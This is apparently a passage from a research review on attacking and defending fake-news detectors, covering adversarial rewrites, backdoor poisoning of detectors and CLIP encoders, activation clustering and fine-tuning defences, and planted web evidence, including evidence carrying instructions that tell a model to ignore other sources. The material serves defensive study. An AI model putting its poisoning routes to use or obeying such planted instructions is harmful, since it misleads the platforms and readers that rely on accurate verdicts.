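*Improving the Robustness of Rumor Detection Models with Metadata-Augmented Evasive Rumor Datasets* (2025) tests detectors on rumours made to resemble real posts and evade detection. These rumours lowered the accuracy of leading detectors by up to 29.5%, and adding such rumours to the training data raised it by up to 14.62%. Both figures are maximums and may come from different detectors, so they don't show what share of the lost accuracy the defence restored. The detector with the largest loss could have recovered much less than half of it.

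### New kinds of text and attackers who respond

A defence trained on hostile text is most useful if it also works on kinds of text it has not trained on. CogniDir's main tests took training and test comments from the same three language models and the same prompt template. Tong and colleagues came closer to testing new material with the earlier version, when they removed one group of hostile comments at a time. On Weibo16, this lowered macro-F1 from 0.945 to between 0.728 and 0.751, below the 0.788 the detector scored under attack with no adversarial training. If the test still contained all three groups, training on two of them gave no protection against the mixture. Removing the adaptive shares lowered the score even more, to 0.568. The balance between groups seems unlikely to matter that much, so the experiment may have changed something else as well.

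*MANTIS* includes a clearer test, in which a detector's accuracy on PolitiFact was 93.7% on original articles and at least 90.0% on the kinds of rewrite used in training. On four sets of publisher-style rewrites from the *Sheep's Clothing* study, which it had not trained on, accuracy was between 82.2% and 88.9%. Much of the protection carried over, but accuracy fell by up to three times as much as on familiar rewrites. A version trained on English entertainment news was only 61.3% accurate on Chinese posts from Weibo before any rewriting, and the rewrites then changed 18.8% of its correct verdicts.

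SINCon never trains on hostile text, so every planted message is already new to it, and its weakness is more likely to lie in where the messages are placed than in what they say. The attack and the defence rank messages by the same formula, based on their connections, so SINCon's training hides exactly the messages that the attacker replies to. An attacker who knew this could spread replies across moderately connected messages instead. Zhang and colleagues changed the detector used to prepare the attack, but not the attacker's rule for placing messages.

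Some defences train the detector against an attack that adapts to it. *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to search for rewriting instructions that make articles especially hard for the current detector to classify. *RADAR* (2026) goes further by turning the detector's decisions into written criticism, which a second model uses to revise its fake articles before the detector trains on them. RADAR's detector also improved against an attacker that was not used in training, which is early evidence that its gains are not limited to the attacker it trained with.

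Once a detector is trained, an attacker can keep revising a post and testing it on the detector. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* lists the ability to make many queries among the main risk factors. Limiting how often one account can test new wordings would therefore make such attacks harder, whichever training method the platform uses.

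## Can poisoned training data be found and removed?

Developers can remove poisoned training data if they have access to the data and the trained model represents poisoned samples differently from clean ones. In the only such test on a multi-modal fake news detector, removing the poisoned samples restored accuracy almost to normal. The other results below come from classifiers that take a single kind of input, CLIP encoders, and general vision-language models that answer questions about pictures.

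### How a backdoor differs from an attack on a finished detector

An attacker using FGSM must compute a new pixel change for every photograph, and that change depends on the detector's weights. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the trigger first, and the model learns to respond to it during training. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a road-sign classifier trained on stop signs that carry a sticker and the label "speed limit". Anyone can then make the classifier misread a stop sign by putting such a sticker on the sign. Similarly, someone posting the crocodile picture would add the same few bright pixels they add to every other false post, without computing gradients.

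Unlike planting false web evidence, this attack requires someone to tamper with the training first. A dishonest supplier could do this when training is outsourced. A downloaded encoder could also carry a backdoor, because a detector built on it inherits whatever the encoder learned. *Under the Skin* (2026) cites BadVision, an attack that plants backdoors in image encoders that developers then reuse in vision-language models.

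CLIP is especially vulnerable to poisoning. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) reports that poisoning 0.01% of its training data is enough for an almost perfect attack, while attacks on ordinary classifiers generally need 1% to 10%. In a collection of a million image-caption pairs, 0.01% is 100 pairs. Such collections are usually lists of links, so an attacker can replace pictures by buying expired web domains that the links still point to.

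A platform that retrains its detector on new posts lets strangers contribute training data. *Adversarial Data Poisoning for Fake News Detection* (Siciliano, Maiano and colleagues, 2023) shows how an attacker could use this to get a particular story misclassified without altering it or using a trigger. The results are preliminary and come from logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model than the detectors discussed here.

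### What poisoning did to BDANN

Chen and colleagues tested backdoors on BDANN using the Twitter data. They poisoned 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the training samples. The image triggers were 4, 7 or 13 bright pixels. The text triggers were "lol", "cf", "bb" and "well", which they added to the end of a post before setting its label to "real".

Accuracy fell to 63.70% when half the texts were poisoned. The choice of trigger word made little difference. Poisoning a larger share of the texts or images did more damage, as did using larger pixel triggers.

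The one exception was the run with 10% of samples poisoned and a 13-pixel trigger, which did more damage than the pattern predicted. Chen and colleagues found that nearly all the triggers in that run had landed on images of two widely shared events, Hurricane Sandy and the Sochi Olympics. A trigger on such a popular image affects many training samples at once. This explanation makes sense, but it rests on one random draw.

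### Why accuracy is a poor measure of a backdoor

A well-made backdoor barely changes overall accuracy. Suppose a test set has 1,000 posts, half of them fake, and a detector labels 90% of each kind correctly. An attacker adds the trigger to ten fake posts, nine of which the detector would otherwise have caught, and the detector now labels all ten real. Accuracy falls only from 90% to 89.1%, although the backdoor worked every time. If every post carried the trigger, the detector would label them all real and its accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

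The usual measure is therefore the attack success rate. For a backdoor that makes fake posts pass as real, it is

attack success rate = triggered fake posts labelled real ÷ all triggered fake posts.

In the example, the attack success rate is 100%. It should be compared with the detector's ordinary error rate, because a detector with no backdoor that misses 10% of fake posts would also have an "attack success rate" of 10%.

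Chen and colleagues report accuracy but no attack success rate, and they don't say how many of their test posts carried triggers. If none did, an accuracy of 63.70% means the poisoned labels reduced the detector's accuracy on clean posts. A buyer would notice that on validation data, so the attack would have failed as a hidden backdoor. If many did, the figure doesn't separate successful attacks from ordinary mistakes.

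### Activation clustering, step by step

Chen and colleagues defended BDANN with activation clustering, which Chen, Carvalho and colleagues introduced in 2018. The method relies on the idea that a poisoned model gives clean and triggered samples the same label for different reasons. For example, the model might label a genuine flood report real because of its content, and the crocodile post real because of the bright pixels. This difference should show up in the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce a label.

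1. Train the model on the suspect data, poison included.
2. Run every training sample through the model and record the activations of its last hidden layer, just before the verdict.
3. Group the samples by label and treat each group separately.
4. Reduce each sample's activations to about ten numbers, because distances become less informative when there are thousands of them.
5. Split each group into two clusters with k-means, which assigns every sample to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until they settle.
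6. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.
7. Remove the poisoned cluster and retrain from scratch, or correct its labels and continue training.

Step 6 is necessary because k-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tried three ways to judge the clusters. The simplest compares their sizes. Clean groups usually split roughly in half, and at worst 70 to 30, while a group with 15% poison split 85 to 15. The second uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. The researchers suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, but two of their ten poisoned groups scored only 0.09 and 0.10, and clean groups scored up to 0.11.

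The third way worked best. It trains a new model without the suspect cluster, then uses it to classify the cluster. The new model has never learned the trigger, so it classifies the samples by their content. Suppose a cluster holds 500 posts labelled "real", and the new model classifies 50 of them as real and 450 as fake. The ratio is 50 ÷ 450, or 0.11, and any cluster with a ratio below 1 counts as poisoned.

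On handwritten digits, road signs and film reviews, activation clustering separated poisoned samples from clean ones with 99.9% to 100% accuracy. The film reviews are the closest case to Chen and colleagues' text triggers, since the poisoned ones were positive reviews with the signature "travelerthehorse" added at the end and the label "negative". Clustering the digits by their raw pixels instead of the model's activations was only 58.6% accurate when 10% were poisoned. Further training on corrected labels repaired the model in 14 rounds, compared with 80 for training from scratch.

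### The result on BDANN

When 10% of BDANN's training samples were poisoned with the 13-pixel trigger, its accuracy after activation clustering was 88.43%, almost the same as the clean detector's. This is good evidence that the cleaned data could still be used to train an accurate detector, but weaker evidence that the backdoor was gone, because a detector with a working backdoor can be just as accurate on ordinary posts.

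The setting may also have been easy. The trigger was thirteen pixels, the largest used, and *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that poisoned and clean samples separate poorly when the trigger is as subtle as a single pixel. In this setting, the triggers also landed on popular images. If the defence test used the same poisoned data, many poisoned posts shared a picture and had nearly identical image features, which would help k-means to group them.

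At higher poisoning rates, a rule that removes the smaller cluster could delete the clean posts instead of the poisoned ones. Suppose half the training posts are real, and the attacker adds a trigger to a random half of all posts and labels them "real". The "real" group then contains these posts, which are 50% of the data, and the untouched real posts, which are 25%. Two thirds of the group carry the trigger, so the untouched posts form the smaller cluster. With 10% poisoning, only 18% of the group carry the trigger.

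Activation clustering is also poorly matched to the attacker Chen and colleagues describe. It assumes that the attacker can change the data but not the training, and that the defender has the poisoned data to search. A malicious developer who trains the model can add the triggers privately and deliver only the finished detector. If the buyer then runs activation clustering on their own clean copy of the data, there is no poison to find.

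### When poisoned and clean samples do not separate

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every backdoor defence must assume something about the data or the attack, because a trigger is otherwise indistinguishable from an ordinary feature. Activation clustering, for example, assumes that poisoned and clean samples form separate clusters in the model's activations.

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) tested this on CIFAR-10, the dataset of tiny pictures used in the purification tests. Activation clustering removed all the poison from a simple patch attack but none from attacks designed to avoid separation. It also removed at most a third of the poison from five other existing attacks. SPECTRE, a stronger method, removed at least 96% of the poison from each of these five, so their poisoned samples did separate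 from the clean ones, but activation clustering missed the separation.

Activation clustering did worse still in *BackdoorMBTI* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests seven defences on images, text and speech. The method found only 27% to 46% of the poisoned samples, with F1 scores of 14% to 16%. These scores imply that about one in ten of the flagged samples was poisoned, which is the same as the default poisoning rate, so flagging samples at random would have worked about as well.

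That is hard to reconcile with Qi and colleagues' perfect result against a simple patch on the same image dataset. The amount of poison may explain part of the gap. Qi and colleagues used 150 poisoned images, while poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10's training images and giving them all one label would make about half the images with that label poisoned, so any rule based on cluster size would fail. The two studies may also have implemented the method differently. Chen and colleagues' success with BDANN therefore doesn't show that activation clustering would work on other detectors, and it would need to be checked carefully on each one.

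Some triggers arise without an attacker. In the Weibo data, for example, a news agency's logo could become a trigger for "real", because the real posts come from authoritative outlets. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that activation clustering could not distinguish image sets containing samples with such natural triggers from clean sets.

### Cleaning the data behind a CLIP encoder

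Activation clustering sorts samples by label, but CLIP learns from captions and has no labels. Huang and colleagues instead looked at how crowded each sample's surroundings are among the encoder's outputs. Poisoned samples had much emptier neighbourhoods than clean ones. One of the scores they used is

score(q) = average over the k nearest neighbours o of [d(q) ÷ d(o)],

where d is the distance from a sample to its own k-th nearest neighbour. If that distance is 0.6 for a suspect image and 0.3 for each of its neighbours, the score is 2. A typical clean sample scores about 1.

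Huang and colleagues used these scores to find poisoned samples with high accuracy, and cleaning a dataset of a million or more pairs took 15 minutes on four graphics processors. They also found an unintentional backdoor in CC3M, a widely used collection of web images and captions. A popular CLIP model released by the OpenCLIP project had already learned this backdoor, so a developer can download a backdoored encoder even if nobody meant to plant one.

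Finding the poisoned data takes little compute, but the encoder then needs retraining on the cleaned data. People building fake news detectors usually download CLIP to avoid training an encoder themselves.

### Repairing a finished model

A buyer who has only a finished detector can try fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller set of trusted samples. It worked most consistently of the seven defences in BackdoorMBTI. Yu and colleagues tested it on images (CIFAR-10), text (SST-2, sentences labelled positive or negative) and short spoken commands. Each model took one kind of input, and no task involved misinformation. The table shows five of their results, in per cent.

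| Data | Trigger | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Visible patch | 77.1 | 78.4 | 94.9 | 3.5 |
| Images | Slight warping | 78.0 | 78.3 | 99.4 | 9.0 |
| Text | Added token | 85.8 | 79.6 | 99.8 | 17.8 |
| Text | Added sentence | 88.1 | 79.7 | 100.0 | 26.4 |
| Text | Sentence structure | 85.1 | 79.2 | 95.3 | 23.1 |

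The comparison makes fine-tuning look less effective at removing backdoors from text than it may be, because ordinary mistakes can count as successful attacks. SST-2 has only two labels, and the fine-tuned models got about 20% of ordinary sentences wrong, so an attack success rate of 18% may consist entirely of ordinary mistakes. The same caution applies to fake news detectors, which also choose between two labels. Ordinary mistakes can't explain all the remaining attack success, however, because a fourth text attack, which altered the model's weights, still succeeded about half the time after fine-tuning.

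Accuracy on text fell by six to eight points. Fine-pruning, which first removes parts of the network that stay inactive on clean inputs, did far more damage there. It reduced the attack success rate of the added token to 0%, but accuracy fell to 50.9% because the model gave every sentence the same label.

Fine-tuning BDANN would require a set of tweets checked for both triggers and wrong labels. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested fine-tuning on a fake news detector.

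### Testing a model's response to a scrambled prompt

Another option is to check each input as it arrives, without changing the model. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model* for vision-language models that may have acquired a backdoor during fine-tuning. They noticed that a model attends less to the question when the picture contains a trigger.

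Their method, Trap on Text, asks the model about the same picture twice, once with the original prompt and once with every token of it replaced by a random one. A clean model should change its answer and become less certain. Trap on Text flags the picture if the two answers share a phrase of some minimum length and the model's uncertainty hardly changes. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of each token in the answer,

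H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to each possible token. Two tokens at 50% each give 0.69, while 97% and 3% give 0.13.

Rong and colleagues tested LLaVA and InternVL on ScienceQA and IconQA, two sets of questions about pictures and diagrams. The backdoor made the models reply that they couldn't answer. Trap on Text lowered the attack success rate from 91–100% to at most 0.3%, with practically no loss of accuracy on clean questions. DiffPure, the diffusion purifier described earlier, left the success rate at 77–99%, so a defence that removes adversarial perturbations may leave a trigger intact.

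Rong and colleagues also tested their method against two attacks designed to evade it, and the attacks' success rate stayed below 5%. One of these attacks, which required a trigger in both the picture and the text, was a weak test because it succeeded only 22% to 32% of the time even with no defence.

It's unclear whether the method would work for fake news. A refusal to answer a science question is easy to recognise as odd, but "real" and "fake" are both normal answers for a detector. If a detector relies on images, its verdict may also stay the same when the caption is scrambled, for example because the photograph is visibly doctored. Chen and colleagues found that swapping the texts of real and fake posts made little difference to BDANN, so a test based on changing the text could flag many unpoisoned posts.

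Other defences for vision-language models act during training. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes BYE, which uses the model's attention to find suspicious samples and retrains without them. BYE requires a model that generates its output one token at a time, so it would be better suited to an LVLM detector than to BDANN. *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (2026) describes a framework that suppressed six kinds of attack on two tasks at low to moderate poisoning rates.

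### Backdoors combined with altered posts

Chen and colleagues describe two attacks in which a malicious developer works with the person posting the news. In one, the developer plants an image trigger, and the poster adds it to a photograph and substitutes characters in the caption. In the other, the developer plants a text trigger, and the poster adds it to a caption and perturbs the photograph with FGSM. They give examples of both attacks but no accuracy figures, and they do not test a defence against either.

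Removing the backdoor would probably help more against the first attack than the second. Altered characters barely affected BDANN in the earlier tests, so the first attack would have little effect without the image trigger. In the second, the perturbed photograph could still fool the detector by itself. A developer would have to combine activation clustering or fine-tuning with a defence for images and test them together.

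## Are detectors built on large vision-language models and web evidence easier to defend?

Detectors that look up evidence are easier to defend in one way, because developers can filter the evidence without retraining the model. In the main test on multi-modal detectors, filtering restored at least two thirds of the accuracy that planted evidence had removed, and often nearly all of it. But searching the web is also what exposes these detectors to planted evidence, a risk older detectors don't have, and a large vision-language model (LVLM) can still misjudge a post whose text or image someone has altered.

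### From a post to a verdict

The fact-checking system in *RW-Post* (2026) has five components, each a model with its own instructions. The first plans what to check, which for the crocodile post might include whether the metro flooded at all. The second searches the web for text, drops irrelevant results and rates how reliable the remaining sources are. The third examines the photograph for inconsistencies, the fourth reasons from the evidence to a verdict, and the fifth writes an explanation.

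Simpler detectors give one model the post and a short list of search results. *Mitigating GenAI-powered Evidence Pollution for Out-of-Context Misinformation Detection* (Yan, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors that search in both directions. They use the photograph to find text from pages where it has appeared, and the caption to find other pictures of the event. If the crocodile photograph turns up on an old page about a river jetty, the post is almost certainly fake. EANN could not discover this, because nothing in the post shows where the photograph came from.

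Pixel attacks remain possible, since an LVLM still uses an image encoder to turn the photograph into numbers. Robust encoders and purification are therefore as relevant here as for older detectors. Searching the web for evidence adds new risks, because an attacker can publish pages that confirm a false post, contradict a true one or contain instructions addressed to the model.

### Restyled news

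In *Drifting Away from Truth* (AAAI 2026), Li, Wu and colleagues tested six LVLM detectors on DriftBench, a benchmark of 16,000 items based on 4,000 image-caption pairs, half real and half fake. Each original fake pairs a genuine photograph with a caption from a different news report. GPT-4o reworded captions, and an image generator made new versions of photographs with the same content. Some fake items instead got an invented caption, with or without a matching generated picture.

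F1 fell by 14.8% on average. This figure appears to be in percentage points and to cover items with restyled images and original captions, because the six detectors' losses on those items average 14.75 points. Rewording the captions of real items did much less harm than restyling their images. According to the appendix of an earlier version of the paper, *Drifting Away from Truth* (2025), GPT-4o-mini recognised 75.6% of real items in their original form, 74.7% with reworded captions and 35.6% with restyled images.

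Some of these errors are debatable, because DriftBench still counts an item as real after its news photograph is replaced by a generated version. Even if that version conveys the same meaning, it doesn't show the event, and a platform might want its detector to flag it. Restyling also weakens the evidence, because an image search is less likely to find pages with a newly generated picture.

### A single planted item

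Li and colleagues then contaminated the evidence by adding a false item to the five search results the detector already had. GPT-4o wrote the item to support a fake caption or contradict a real one. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the year each model or method first appeared.

| Detector | Year | Original items | Restyled images | Restyled images and planted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
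| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 83.3 | 64.4 | 44.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 88.3 | 72.4 | 66.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 2023 | 73.7 | 63.7 | 37.2 |
| CMIE | 2025 | 90.9 | 72.4 | 66.8 |
| SNIFFER | 2024 | 84.3 | 73.5 | 70.3 |
| LEMMA | 2024 | 79.6 | 68.9 | 41.9 |

Three of the six ended with accuracy below 50%, the level expected from random guessing on this balanced data. GPT-4o-mini failed mostly on real posts. The share of these it recognised fell from 35.7% to 3.3%, while the share of fakes it caught fell only from 93.1% to 86.0%. Against this model, planted evidence would be more useful for discrediting a true report than for getting a false one accepted.

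The test assumes that the attacker has already placed the false item in the search results. The prompt for the three general models also described the list as titles connected with the image, which gave them little indication that one entry came from somewhere else.

CMIE's F1 fell from 72.5 to 66.6 on real items and from 72.3 to 66.9 on fake ones. LEMMA's fell much further, from 72.7 to 42.7 on real items and from 63.7 to 41.2 on fake ones, and its accuracy fell by 27.0 points, more than any other detector's. Li and colleagues write that both detectors "maintain more stable F1 scores" because they have dedicated mechanisms for filtering and interpreting evidence, but only CMIE's scores fit that description.

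The difference may come from what each method improves. LEMMA improves the search queries, which can't help if the attacker adds an item after the search. CMIE looks for deeper connections between image and text and tries to reduce noise in the evidence it receives. SNIFFER, the steadiest of the six, is an LVLM tuned to check whether the people and things in a photograph match the caption. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost only 5.7 points without any such mechanism, so the choice of underlying model matters too.

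### Filtering evidence by comparing text with images

Yan and colleagues tested a filter of this kind. They had GPT-4 write false or distracting text from each caption and used an image generator to make variants of each photograph. They added both to the genuine search results for four detectors. SNIFFER and GPT-4o (2024) are large vision-language models, while CCN and RED-DOT are smaller detectors that use CLIP features and web evidence.

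Their defence first ranks the evidence with CLIP:

score(T) = cos(CLIP(I), CLIP(T)) and score(V) = cos(CLIP(C), CLIP(V)).

From the text and image evidence, the detector first keeps the one text that best fits the post's image and the five images that best fit the post's caption. A second step finds the text most similar to the caption and checks whether it is consistent with the post's image. Neither step needs training.

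One of their examples pairs a photograph of the tennis player Tim Henman at a funeral with a caption about the politician Nick Clegg campaigning in Oldham. The planted texts describe Clegg in Oldham, so they match the caption but not the photograph. When the texts are ranked by how well they match the photograph, a genuine sentence about Henman at the funeral comes first, and SNIFFER correctly classifies the post as false.

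The next table shows accuracy (%) on two collections of posts with misused photographs, NewsCLIPpings and VERITE. NewsCLIPpings is the source of DriftBench's items, while VERITE comes from fact-checking websites.

| Detector | Dataset | Clean evidence | Planted evidence | With both steps | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCN | NewsCLIPpings | 84.3 | 71.8 | 80.2 | 67% |
| RED-DOT | NewsCLIPpings | 85.0 | 73.8 | 84.7 | 97% |
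| SNIFFER | NewsCLIPpings | 88.9 | 76.4 | 88.8 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | NewsCLIPpings | 87.3 | 77.7 | 88.0 | 108% |
| CCN | VERITE | 67.3 | 55.9 | 65.5 | 85% |
| RED-DOT | VERITE | 64.3 | 48.8 | 63.2 | 93% |
| SNIFFER | VERITE | 73.7 | 59.4 | 72.8 | 94% |
| GPT-4o | VERITE | 77.5 | 64.3 | 75.4 | 84% |

These are strong results from actual multi-modal detectors. They show that SNIFFER's robustness depends heavily on how much of the evidence is planted. It lost 12.4 points here on NewsCLIPpings, where planted texts slightly outnumbered genuine ones, but only 3.2 on DriftBench, where the attacker added one item to five existing ones. With a quarter of the evidence planted, it lost 7.6 points.

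The text the filter ranked first was genuine 72.8% of the time, compared with about 48% for a random choice, so SNIFFER still relied on a planted text for more than a quarter of posts. Yan and colleagues suggest that planted texts can still contain background that helps the detector. The second step also gives the detector an extra check that it lacked in the clean test, which might explain why GPT-4o did better than it had on clean evidence. Running both steps on clean evidence would show how much they help when there is no attack.

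Yan and colleagues made their false evidence in a way that suits their filter very well. The filter compares texts with the photograph and images with the caption, but they wrote the false texts from the caption alone and made the false images from the photograph. The filter's success would also depend heavily on the post. A false report about a crocodile in the metro mentions an animal and water that are in the picture, so CLIP would be less likely to reject it than a report about Nick Clegg next to a picture of Tim Henman.

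Planted false text did more damage than planted false images to all four detectors on both datasets. On NewsCLIPpings, for instance, SNIFFER's accuracy was 78.6% with false text alone and 82.3% with false images alone. These detectors' text evidence therefore needs more protection than their image evidence, whereas the older detectors' weak point was the photograph in the post.

### Popular sources, votes and warnings

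Yan and colleagues also tried four simpler defences. The table gives accuracy with planted evidence, again in per cent.

| Defence | SNIFFER, NewsCLIPpings | SNIFFER, VERITE | GPT-4o, NewsCLIPpings | GPT-4o, VERITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4 | 59.4 | 77.7 | 64.3 |
| Keep only the million most popular websites | 73.7 | 60.2 | 76.9 | 64.6 |
| Split the evidence into groups and vote | 68.5 | 64.8 | 72.3 | 65.0 |
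| Train a classifier to spot generated evidence | 79.0 | 69.0 | 81.7 | 72.1 |
| Warn the model in its prompt | 79.5 | 69.5 | 83.5 | 66.0 |
| Rank and check text against images | 88.8 | 72.8 | 88.0 | 75.4 |

A website's popularity is a poor guide to its reliability. Social media sites and forums are among the most popular websites, and anyone can post there, while a small local paper that covered the flood might not be among them. Voting works best when false evidence appears in only a minority of the groups, which is unlikely when about half of the evidence is planted.

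Warnings help more, but they don't solve most of the problem. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests general research agents, which search the web to answer questions, in environments with misleading evidence. Accuracy fell from 81.7% to 15.7% for one agent and from 70.0% to 22.0% for another. A general instruction to verify the evidence raised the number of correct answers under attack from 12 to 28 out of 100. Less credible sources misled the agent less often, but still more than half the time. With GPT-5.4, a model from 2026, the agent deferred to the false claim in 84.0% of cases when it appeared in a trade publication's review, and in 54.3% when it came from a hesitant, anonymous forum post.

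Training a model to judge evidence may work better than prompting it to do so. *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a small multi-modal agent to score search results and ignore misleading ones. During training, GPT-5 is given the correct answer and rates each result; afterwards, the agent has to rate results alone. Accuracy improved, but the experiments used ordinary noisy results and no attacker. To handle false text and images, *Trust Before Fusion* (2026) produces one answer from the model's memory, one from text evidence, and one from text and images together, then chooses among them. The system can therefore fall back on memory when all its evidence is bad, although memory is little help with very recent news.

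Even a perfect filter for false evidence would not prevent every error. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) found that search agents also make errors when they find true evidence about a slightly different question. For example, a detector could accept the invented post about a crocodile in a flooded metro because it found a genuine report of one in another city. Telling the agent to check that the evidence matches the exact terms of the question reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

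People reviewing the detector's verdicts would face the same false evidence. Yan and colleagues showed ten false posts to 20 participants, who reversed 41.8% of their initially correct verdicts after reading planted evidence. The test was small, but it suggests human review needs its own safeguards.

### Checking each part of a claim separately

Some systems split a claim into smaller questions and look for evidence on each. For the crocodile post, the questions might be whether the metro flooded, whether anyone saw a crocodile there and when the photograph first appeared. A false page about one question then has less influence on the verdict.

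*FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with text claims and systems running the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini. It measured how often planted evidence reversed a correct verdict. With planted items equal to 8% of the genuine ones, an older attack reversed 57.4% of these verdicts in a system that checks the claim as a whole, compared with 42.4% in DEFAME and 45.3% in InFact, which both split claims into parts. Splitting helped much less against the paper's new attack, Fact2Fiction, which reversed 65.7% in the whole-claim system, 63.6% in DEFAME and 59.9% in InFact.

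He and colleagues also tested two added defences with fewer planted items, equal to 1% of the genuine ones. Paraphrasing the claim before checking it lowered Fact2Fiction's success rate from 42.4% to 39.4% on DEFAME and from 46.0% to 39.4% on InFact. Removing groups of suspiciously similar evidence worked better, lowering the rate to 26.0% on DEFAME and 26.6% on InFact. The same filter cut the older attack's success rate on DEFAME from 33.5% to 10.0%, so how well a defence works against one kind of planted evidence does not reliably predict how well it works against another.

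In *GPE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter comparison with two newer models, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They gave each method the same three pieces of evidence on each of 638 text claims, after replacing none, one, two or all three with false ones. The methods chose among six labels, ranging from "true" to "false" and including "uncertain", so random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The table gives GPT-5.4's accuracy in per cent when the false evidence consisted of genuine articles with key facts changed.

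| Method | None replaced | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct judgement | 50.2 | 38.7 | 33.2 | 18.2 |
| Check each fact separately (SAFE) | 49.2 | 16.8 | 11.0 | 4.4 |
| Argue both sides, then judge (RAFTS) | 51.7 | 9.2 | 7.1 | 9.1 |
| Assess the evidence in stages (STEEL) | 53.9 | 32.9 | 17.1 | 6.3 |

When one item of evidence was replaced, checking facts separately with SAFE did worse than making a single judgement, for both models and all four kinds of false evidence in the study. Requiring an exact match among six labels is strict, but a score that gives partial credit for near misses led to the same conclusion here. With one altered article, GPT-5.4's partial-credit score fell from 77.2 to 69.8 with a single judgement and from 82.4 to 53.7 with SAFE.

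These results may be compatible with those of He and colleagues. DEFAME and InFact run a new search for each question, so a false page written about the whole claim often doesn't turn up. In the *GPE* test, every method had to use the same three items, so the false ones could affect the check on each fact. If this is right, the protection comes mainly from the separate searches, and splitting a claim without them adds little.

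STEEL's one clear advantage was against evidence containing planted instructions. When two of the three items told the model to ignore other evidence and give a particular verdict, GPT-5.4 was right 53.3% of the time with STEEL and 7.5% with a direct judgement. Wang and colleagues attribute this to STEEL's separate stages, which keep raw documents away from the final decision. STEEL offered no such protection against documents with altered facts, which look like ordinary evidence at every stage.

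### Attacks on the post itself

Attackers can leave the evidence alone and reword the claim. In *CAMOUFLAGE*, Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues (2025) tested reworded text claims on four systems that check claims against evidence, counting only claims that each system had first judged correctly. The attack's average success rate was 46.92%, raised by a rate of 97.02% against ClaimBuster, an old system. ClaimBuster often replied that it lacked enough information, which counted as a wrong answer. The rate was 40.34% for a system using GPT-4o-mini, 30.35% for one using Qwen2-VL-72B (both 2024 models) and 19.95% for Perplexity's commercial service.

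Having GPT-4o rewrite each claim in plain language before the check reduced the success rates to 58.28%, 20.77%, 10.57% and 10.43% respectively. This stopped between 40% and 65% of the attacks that had succeeded without it. Bethany and colleagues tested the defence only on claims reworded by attackers who did not know about the simplification step.

Raza, Vayani and colleagues (2025), in *VLDBench*, altered the text and images of news articles. Their benchmark has 31,339 articles with pictures, which the models judge without searching for evidence. Text changes included synonyms, misspellings and added negations, while image changes included blur, noise and resizing. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, a 2024 model, had an F1 of 72.45 on unaltered articles. Its score fell by 2.0 points with text changes, 2.8 with image changes, 5.6 with mismatched text and images, and 10.2 with changes to both inputs.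 The other seven vision-language models in the comparison followed the same pattern, losing 9.8 to 12.6 points when both inputs changed.

None of these changes used the model's gradient, so a deliberate attack could do more damage. But adding a negation or a mismatched picture can make the original label wrong, so some of the answers counted as errors may be correct.

Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-11B on the benchmark did not make it robust. When Raza and colleagues attacked text and image together, the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell to 53.54%, below the roughly 57% it would get by labelling every article as disinformation. The size of the drop is less certain than the final accuracy, because the paper reports it as 22.36 points in a table and 26.4% in the text, and the table's starting accuracy belongs to a smaller model.

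### Do stronger models resist misleading text?

Fake posts often pair a photograph with a caption that contradicts it. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured how often vision-language models follow misleading text over an image, using general questions about pictures rather than news posts. They chose 920 multiple-choice questions that all 11 models answered correctly, then added a message arguing for a wrong answer. After one such message, accuracy fell by 48.2% on average.

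Among the models, which date from 2024 and 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro still answered 84.6% of the questions correctly, GPT-4o 69.9%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 27.4% and GPT-4o-mini 16.3%. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same family, but accuracy on ordinary questions was a poor predictor of resistance to misleading messages. Before the questions were selected, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B and GPT-4o had almost the same accuracy, 86.7% and 86.4%. After one misleading message, Qwen's accuracy was 30.3%, less than half of GPT-4o's.

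Telling the four commercial models to examine the image carefully and answer according to what it shows raised their accuracy by 4.4 to 8.6 points. Zhang and colleagues had switched off the models' extended reasoning, and leaving it on might have helped the models detect the contradiction.

These differences suggest that replacing the underlying model could improve a detector more than adding a warning. GPT-4o-mini, which did worst here, was also the model used in several of the tests with weak results above, including those on DriftBench and in the Fact2Fiction tests. But a newer model is not enough by itself. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the newest models in these tests, both from the first half of 2026, still lost more than 11 points each with a direct judgement when one of three articles was altered. Those tests used text claims, so they don't show whether either model would notice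 that a planted report contradicts the photograph in a post.

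## Do the reported gains survive an attacker who knows the defence?

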